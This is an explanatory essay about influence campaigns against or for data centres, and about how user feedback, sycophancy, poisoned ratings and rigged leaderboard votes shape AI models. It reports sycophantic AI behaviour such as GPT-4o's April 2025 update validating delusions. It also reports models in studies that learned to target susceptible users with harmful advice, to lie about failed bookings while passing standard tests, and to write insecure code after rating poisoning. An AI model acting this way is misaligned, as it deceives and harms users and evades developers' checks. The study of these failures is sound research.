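Fake accounts have taken the industry's side as well. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified over 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts whose operators pose as other people. They had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025, mostly about limits on chip exports. They claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. X listed about 80% of them as American, but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to one leading advocate of export controls.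 One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests the operator works for several clients. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had not been able to identify who was behind them. The posts served Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't show the company paid for them.

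### Whether donors manufacture concern about AI safety

The industry makes a similar accusation against its critics. Nvidia has described proposed limits on chip exports as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers". Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI safety with four experts, two of them from China. Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, called it "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, answered in WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that American and Chinese officials and experts had held high-level talks before.

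Lyman's institute published a report alleging that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together against data centres. The report offered little direct evidence of such a campaign, according to Michigan Public, and several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese money. WIRED notes that the report's examples of Chinese state media "openly campaigning" were stories about data centre protests and energy costs, subjects that American outlets had also covered many times.

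A better argument is that wealthy donors openly pay for much of the organised work on AI safety. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and publishes its grants. Openly declared grants are not in themselves astroturfing, but they pay for researchers, polls and lobbyists, so the movement's visibility in Washington is a poor measure of how many people agree with it. The visibility of the groups that Brockman and Andreessen support is a poor measure of agreement for the same reason.

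Donors' involvement is also no reason to dismiss the public's answers to surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Donor-funded groups may have persuaded some of these people, but people who have been persuaded still hold their opinions sincerely. However, these groups can't count all 68% as supporters, because some may want more regulation to protect privacy or jobs and not share the fears of AI safety researchers.

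### Real opposition dismissed as foreign

Kevin O'Leary, a television personality, is a leading investor in Stratos, a data centre complex planned for 40,000 acres of Utah. On 4 May 2026, protesters packed the public meeting where county commissioners approved resolutions letting it proceed. O'Leary then claimed that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid and bused in, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune noted that he gave no evidence and that the Salt Lake Tribune disputed the claim in its reporting.

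A week later, O'Leary said on Fox Business that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. 404 Media reported that he called Chinese funding "an irrefutable fact" in a video later that month. The non-profit said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were involved. Michigan Public checked its tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade.

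On 25 June, O'Leary withdrew the accusation, writing that he had "no evidence" that China or its ruling party funded either organisation or the people he had named. Three weeks later, the two organisations and their founders sued him and Fox News for defamation. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said it would help uncover a misinformation campaign against the project, while Fox said it had corrected the record on every programme where he made the comments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by*).

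O'Leary may have been right that bots wrote some of the hostile comments on his social media accounts. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that some posts about Stratos came from South Asia and North Africa. But fake comments online are no evidence that the opposition at a county meeting isn't genuine. In June, two of the commissioners who had voted for the project and the president of the state senate, one of its main supporters, lost their primaries, though perhaps partly for other reasons. O'Leary cut the site to 20,000 acres, with building allowed on half of it.

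Industry groups told Axios that China, its proxies and other countries were behind a wave of posts against data centres, but admitted they couldn't say precisely how many. Their examples included an X user in Poland and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life" run from Bangladesh. A foreign location alone doesn't show that a government is involved. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages, named after different states, which seem to exist to earn money from ads and links. They posted AI-generated pictures of protest messages that farmers had supposedly mowed into fields. One page repeated the true story of a Kentucky woman and her mother who refused $26 million for their farm, but said it happened in Alabama.

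These pages mislead their readers, and some of the images received thousands of likes. But their owners probably chose the subject because it was already popular. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had tracked the debate for a year and told WIRED that Americans were leading it. Graphika had seen no organised foreign campaign apart from the Facebook pages and one network of accounts with AI-generated faces. That network mentioned technology companies only occasionally.

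Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) makes the most detailed case that foreign governments are amplifying the opposition. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats to its clients, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day. It also described covert Russian operations. The clearest fabrications concerned a data centre in Armenia and included a false earthquake warning on an imitation of the news site TechCrunch. Alethea says the opposition in America is real and foreign governments did not create it, but warns of "material disruption" to building projects.

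In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Richards (2026) accepts Alethea's individual findings but disputes what they imply. Richards writes that nearly every example involved translating, reposting or commenting on the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside America. Grouping such posts with fabricated stories makes ordinary reporting look suspect. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest. Its warning about disrupted projects is therefore not backed by evidence that foreign posts have disrupted any.

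Richards is right about that, but a true story can still be used to deceive. When a Chinese operator poses as an American mother and shares an accurate article about electricity prices, the article may inform its readers, but the false identity makes worried American mothers look more numerous than they are. Anyone trying to learn what Americans think should therefore discard the post, though the article is still worth checking to find out whether data centres raise bills.

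The companies that publish these findings have a stake in how people read them. OpenAI needs data centres, and Elon Musk owns both X and AI businesses that depend on data centres. Alethea says it works with clients every day on the problem of manufactured grassroots opposition. According to TNW, Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest".

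Those interests are a reason to check the findings, but don't make the findings false. OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign failed is more credible because the company would have benefited more from reporting a larger threat. OpenAI also has better evidence than outsiders about who ran the accounts, since it could read their prompts and uploaded documents. X has given outsiders much less to check. DiResta, whose former employer analysed such networks, points out that Twitter used to give independent researchers data on the accounts it removed.

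Some readers drew conclusions that the findings can't support. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, used OpenAI's report to call Sanders' efforts "even more reprehensible", while conceding that the Chinese campaign seems to have had little effect. DiResta writes that soon after X's announcement, politicians were talking as if all 200,000 accounts had been working against data centres.

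### Comparing posts, polls and votes on data centres

Data centres are a rare subject on which suspicious posts can be compared with both polls and actual votes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked two random samples of about 1,300 adult citizens whether they opposed new data centres in their area. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* covers data centres across the country. Public First's poll for Politico, reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*, asked about a data centre within three miles of people's homes. Gallup's figure comes from Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Voters decided 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data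 Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

| Evidence | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, data centres nationally | March 2025, December 2025, April 2026 | 14%, 42%, 53% opposed |
| Posts that Linvill recovered | January 2026 | 90 posts |
| Public First, within three miles | January, July 2026 | 28%, 41% opposed |
| Gallup, in the local area | March 2026 | 71% opposed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, in the local area | February–March, June–July 2026 | 49%, 61% opposed |
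| Local ballot measures | November 2026 | Voters against data centres in nearly all |

The levels of opposition differ partly because the polls used different questions. Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people during some of the same weeks, but their figures for opposition are 22 points apart. Annenberg recorded 30% of people as neutral, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Among people in Annenberg's first survey who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same share as in Gallup's poll.

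The 12-point rise between Annenberg's surveys is too large to be a sampling accident, because the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points. Public First found a similar rise of 13 points. Fake accounts on X can't vote, and they can't have inflated Annenberg's result directly, because nobody can volunteer for a random sample. The polls and ballots together are therefore strong evidence that the opposition consists largely of real people.

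The ballot results are less useful for estimating how many people are opposed. Communities usually hold these votes because somebody there has objected to a data centre, so they may be more hostile to data centres than average. A narrow win also counts the same as a landslide.

Real people can still have been influenced by fake posts. A limit on that influence follows from how many people a campaign reaches:

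**change in opinion = share of people reached × net share of them who change their answer**

The second term can't exceed 1, so a campaign can't shift opinion by more points than the percentage of people it reaches, including those who hear its message second-hand. To cause the whole 12-point rise, the posts would have had to reach at least 12% of adult citizens, or roughly 30 million people, and convert every one of them. If they converted one in 20 of the people they reached, they could have caused a rise of at most 5 points, even if they reached every adult citizen. Ninety posts with hardly any engagement can't plausibly have caused the 12-point rise.

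By the same calculation, the paid influencers could have moved public opinion only slightly in the industry's favor. Udinmwen reports that they had a combined 14 million followers. If all were different American adults who saw the posts, they would make up about 5% of the adult population, and converting one in 20 would shift national opinion by about a quarter of a percentage point. The campaigns could matter more if they were aimed at legislators, who may mistake a burst of posts for the views of their voters.

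The timing also counts against the claim that hostility began with China's fake accounts. Opposition in Change Research's polls tripled between March and December 2025, before any of the posts that Linvill recovered. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who froze data centre construction in August 2026, said on Fox News that he had acted on what constituents told him and that China had nothing to do with it. A politician would probably say that whether or not it was true, but it fits the polls.

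The later Facebook pages and state media stories could have contributed to opposition, since they appeared while it was still rising. Some of them probably reached far more people than the January campaign did. Only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), so the rest must have formed their views from news, social media, politicians or other people.

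Annenberg's other questions don't show whether a campaign raised opposition to data centres. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed between the two surveys (42% and 39%), so the cause seems to have been specific to data centres. It could have been new building projects and higher electricity bills, but it could also have been a campaign about data centres and electricity bills.

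To measure the campaigns' effect, researchers would need to know who saw the posts. X could tell independent researchers which users the 200 accounts reached. The researchers could then compare changes in those users' opinions with changes among similar people who never saw the posts.

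## Feedback buttons and what they teach a model

A developer can train a chatbot directly on clicks of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, whereas a post about the model affects it only if somebody at the company reads the post and decides to act. A mistake about what the clicks mean can therefore change the model's behaviour before anyone notices the mistake.

### From a click to a changed model

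One of the fullest descriptions of this process comes from Meta, where Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explained how the company trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Suppose a user gives an answer a thumbs-up. Meta logs the reaction, filters the conversations for privacy and safety, and keeps a varied sample. It then trains a separate model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up, given the conversation so far. For each logged answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

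**loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]**

Here s is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. If p had been 10% for this answer, the loss would be 2.3, and raising p to 20% would lower the loss to 1.6. Training therefore raises the prediction for this answer and for others that resemble it.

Once trained on many clicks, the predictor can score answers that no user has seen, so a developer can use it as a reward model. Developers usually combine several such scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like it. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to sample requests, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

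The weight of each signal can decide which answer wins. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An accurate answer, which points out the flaws, scores 0.8 on the older reward and 0.6 on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w, then:

**combined score = (1 − w) × older reward + w × user feedback**

| Weight of user feedback | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
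|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once feedback has more than 40% of the weight. In general, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is the accurate answer's lead on the older reward (0.2) and b is the flattering answer's lead on feedback (0.3). The threshold also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the developer stretched the feedback scores so that the flattering answer led by 0.6, the threshold would fall to 25%.

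Changes that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the developer tests two new signals, each with a weight of 25%, and both score these answers as user feedback does. The accurate answer still scores higher if either signal is added alone, but adding both leaves the older reward with only half the weight, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

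OpenAI's explanation of its best-known failure with user feedback resembles this example. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

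Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B test, which compared the new version with the current one among a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly "off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

The A/B test was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

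OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had enough evidence of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

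The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because people who tried it came back more often. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data than to the judgement of staff who had spent time with the model.

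It is harder to say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Measuring the effect would require comparing the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the new signal, and OpenAI reported no such comparison. Sycophancy also existed long before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adjusted their feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics to suit the user's stated preferences. The Decoder reports that even the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy.

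Memory may have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The test didn't use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so removing that feedback signal would not remove this source of flattery.

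In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described this feedback as one of the signals it used to teach models how to apply the Model Spec. The change may have been that OpenAI made it a separate reward signal.

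OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying new versions early. Those volunteers could catch problems that staff miss, but people eager to test ChatGPT may not react to it as most users do.

The company has said less about the clicks themselves. In April it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It did not explain what had changed, how much weight the clicks now carried, or whether they were still a reward signal. Outsiders can't tell from that statement whether OpenAI has fixed the problem or only reduced it.

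### People who click and people who stay silent

Even when every rating is sincere, clicks come only from users who choose to give them, and some answers prompt more clicking than others. A predictor like Meta's mixes this up with approval, because it treats silence as the absence of a thumbs-up:

**chance of a thumbs-up = chance of any click × share of clicks that are thumbs-up**

Suppose 1% of users click a feedback button under accurate answers, and 90% of those clicks are thumbs-ups. An accurate answer then has a 0.9% chance of a thumbs-up. If 2% click under flattering answers and 80% of those clicks are thumbs-ups, the chance is 1.6%. The predictor will score flattering answers higher, although the people who clicked were less likely to approve of them. Flattering answers still lead in this example, by 1.2% to 0.8%, if we subtract the thumbs-downs.

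Nie and colleagues found several patterns of this kind. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where the model often thanks people or wishes them good night, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor could predict ratings well from the type of conversation alone.

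Meta concluded that its predictors of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. It used the thumbs-up predictor only to help choose the best of several candidate answers as a training example, and took its main reward from comparisons made by trained annotators. This limits how far training can push the model towards answers that attract clicks, but it doesn't show what users who leave no feedback think. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer and comparing their ratings with the voluntary ones.

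### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

A user can sincerely like an answer that does them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with advice about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The journal version, published under the same title in 2026, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people.

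In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that researchers had set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

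In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one and 21% in the other. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

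These results show that a rating can favour the answer that leaves someone's judgement worse. However, the researchers compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral version, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. Some participants in the live conversations may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions straight afterwards and did not follow what happened to the relationships.

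Feedback clicks from a working product support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over a personal decision. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word. Some users who sent Claude's drafts regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and many people who let Claude write a difficult message may have been glad they did.

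*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the chatbot's flattery, stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. If such people also stop rating personal conversations, a growing share of the remaining ratings will come from users who like being flattered.

An earlier experiment showed that training on user ratings could teach a model to give harmful answers if even a few users rewarded them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Models learned to encourage drug use, or to claim that a failed travel booking had gone through, when those users rewarded such answers.

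The researchers then ran therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking people out of their trips.

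Other language models played the users, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward harmful answers. It does show why an average rating offers little protection. If a model pleases 2% of users by harming them and treats the rest as before, its average rating goes up. Two percent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in April 2025 would be 10 million people.

### Users and everyone else

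Even a perfect measure of what benefits users would leave out people who don't use the product but are affected by it. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, the friend can't rate the response. Non-users may also want different rules for chatbots than users do, and developers can't learn that from users' clicks.

No experiment compares users' clicks on AI answers with the verdicts of a random sample of the public on the same answers. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, who compared three collections of human preferences. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

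| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The researchers take this as evidence against the claim that people generally reward flattery. Agreement is also often the right response, for instance when the user is correct about a fact.

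The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on users' votes. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with it, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI training, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. That would explain the difference on moral claims, but not why the paid workers showed the strongest overall preference for agreement.

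The collections also differ in their requests, answers and instructions, and Community Alignment isn't a random sample of the public, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure how far users' preferences are from the public's. But two developers that trained on different collections would teach their models to handle mistaken moral claims differently, and both could say they had followed human preferences.

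### What could replace or supplement the buttons

Asking for a rating days later would give people time to find out whether the advice worked. This should help most when the outcome is clear, such as whether the code ran or the booking existed. It may help less with personal advice, because someone who never hears the other side has little reason to change their mind. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". Later ratings would also come only from people who choose to respond, and a developer can't easily tell which of many conversations led to a rating.

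Companies can measure retention, the share of users who come back, without asking anyone for a rating. OpenAI tracks how regularly people return and treats this as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. But people also returned more often to the sycophantic version in April, according to The Decoder's summary, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' research were more willing to return to a flattering model. Companies also have a commercial reason to want people back, so retention can rise without users being better off.

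Retention can still help developers detect a model that scores well on automated measures but doesn't please people. Meta compares each new version of its characters with the current one in a week-long test of how many people use them and how much. One version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%. The company concluded that it had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, and it now treats win rates above 65% as a warning. Retention is much less useful for detecting a model that people enjoy but would be better off without.

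Analysing conversations covers users who never click a feedback button. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. A survey or an A/B test could easily miss something that rare. But the method depends on the company's definition of harm. It is also prone to false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about as many false alarms as there are harmful conversations. Transcripts also rarely show what users did after the conversation.

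An interviewer can fill in that part by asking what the user did with the advice, whether they would want the same answer again and what they wish the chatbot had told them. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users show that an AI interviewer can do this with tens of thousands of people. People may still defend advice they have already followed, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. A developer could reduce the second problem by choosing users at random, including those who never click the feedback buttons and those who have stopped using the product, and interviewing them some weeks after a conversation.

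## Deliberate manipulation of ratings and votes

Some people rate AI answers insincerely to change a model or its reputation. Researchers have studied this mostly on public comparison sites, where anyone can vote and the votes produce a published ranking.

The best-known public leaderboard for AI models is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Developers advertise high rankings and can use the votes to choose which version of a model to release. Arena also sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. People can also bet on which company will top a leaderboard, and Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that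 this gives gamblers a reason to cast false votes.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

**P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance. If the site had only two models, the ratings that best fit the votes would satisfy:

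**R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)**

If models A and B have 50 wins each, they are tied. Ten false votes for A make it 60 wins to 50 and put A about 32 points ahead. If each model had 5,000 wins, ten false votes would add only a third of a point, and a 32-point lead would take 1,000 false votes. In both cases, the false votes that produce a 32-point lead are 9% of all votes.

The site fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the comparison. An attacker can therefore help a model without voting for it. If A has often beaten C, false votes for C raise A's rating by making those wins count for more.

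### How many false votes it takes

Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, so an attacker has to work out which models wrote the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could recognise a chosen model with over 95% accuracy in most cases (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). They then added false votes to a copy of the site's records and recalculated the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues also simulated votes on comparisons that didn't involve the model they wanted to promote (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025). Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested several tactics on a smaller set of votes (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

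| Simulation | Real votes | False votes | Effect on the promoted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 322 | From 5th place to 4th |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 | From 5th place to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Up 2 or 3 places, for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

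In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on the model. A model that already has many votes is harder to move, and one just below a cluster of close rivals is easier to raise, because a small gain carries it past several. The 3,127 false votes that took one model from fifth place to first were a tiny fraction of the whole dataset but about 6% of that model's own votes.

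Voting for one model is slow because it rarely appears in comparisons. Those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 requests to the site, giving its operators plenty of activity to notice. Min and colleagues found that rigging every comparison was more efficient. With 20,000 rigged votes, this raised a promoted model about ten places, compared with four when only comparisons involving that model were rigged. The model gained five or six places even if it never came up.

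According to Fleisig and colleagues, the number of false votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its total votes. At that rate, a gain that took 2,000 false votes on a leaderboard with 100,000 votes would take about 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million.

They also found two tactics that need no false votes. In the first, people ask questions only in an area where their favoured model does well, and then vote honestly. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. In the second, someone enters extra copies of models that the favoured model beats and its rivals don't. Adding ten copies of one well-chosen model moved another from 19th place to 4th. Combining the tactics raised one model by 45 places in a ranking of 55. A site that looks only for dishonest votes would miss both tactics,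 because the bias comes from which comparisons take place.

### Whether anyone has rigged the site

In early 2025, Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak reassurance, since a careful attacker's votes would look like anyone else's. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, had a program send 100 requests to the live site, and it got past two systems meant to block bots. This showed that automated access was possible, but not that anyone had used it to change the ranking.

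A Reddit user later claimed to have carried out a real attack. The pseudonymous writer gwern noted that the site, in its reply, never said it had blocked this attack, although the user had given enough detail to identify it. Nobody seems to have confirmed the user's claim.

### Developers who pick their best score

Even when every vote is sincere, a developer can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

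Part of the advantage is luck. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is probably one that got a lucky error. If all the versions are equally good, then:

**expected best score = true score + c × s**

Here s is the standard error of each score, and c depends on the number of versions (0.56 for two, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27). If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, s is about 10, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will on average score 20 points too high.

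Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit is in dispute. The paper's simulation is unconvincing because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. The formula gives a similar answer if s is about 5, which is plausible with that many votes.

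Versions of a model also differ in quality, and private testing helps the developer find the one voters like best, which Arena considers a good thing. But that version may suit the site's voters better than other people, and the public may get a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site described Meta's Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

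Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets any developer test several versions before release, as far as capacity allows. If a tested model is released, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly have. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of voter, so they can't reveal that a developer has tailored a model to the site's users. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score, which it still doesn't do.

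### False feedback that changes a model

False votes on a comparison site distort a model's reputation. If a developer trains on users' ratings, false ratings could also change how the model answers everybody. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small, freely available language models. It assumed an attacker who is an ordinary user, able to write requests and rate the answers but not to write the answers or change the training data directly. The attacker has to get the model to produce a false statement and then give that statement a thumbs-up.

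In one test, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which rewarded claims about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag". When asked to choose between a false claim and a correct answer, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

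These figures make the attack look stronger than it was. A model guessing between two options would score about 51%, so the false ratings may only have made it unsure. When the researchers asked an open question, such as what a wag is, the model gave its original answer. Even after they raised the number of false ratings to 5,000 out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers contained false statements. A second training method had a much weaker effect, with 11% on the multiple-choice test, though the paper calls the results comparable.

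Insecure code was a more serious problem. After training with 200 false ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood.

Sincere ratings also diluted the attack less than one might expect. In a multiple-choice test on fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training. After training on 100 false ratings among 10,000 sincere ones, it chose the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while sincere ratings on other subjects do little to push it back.

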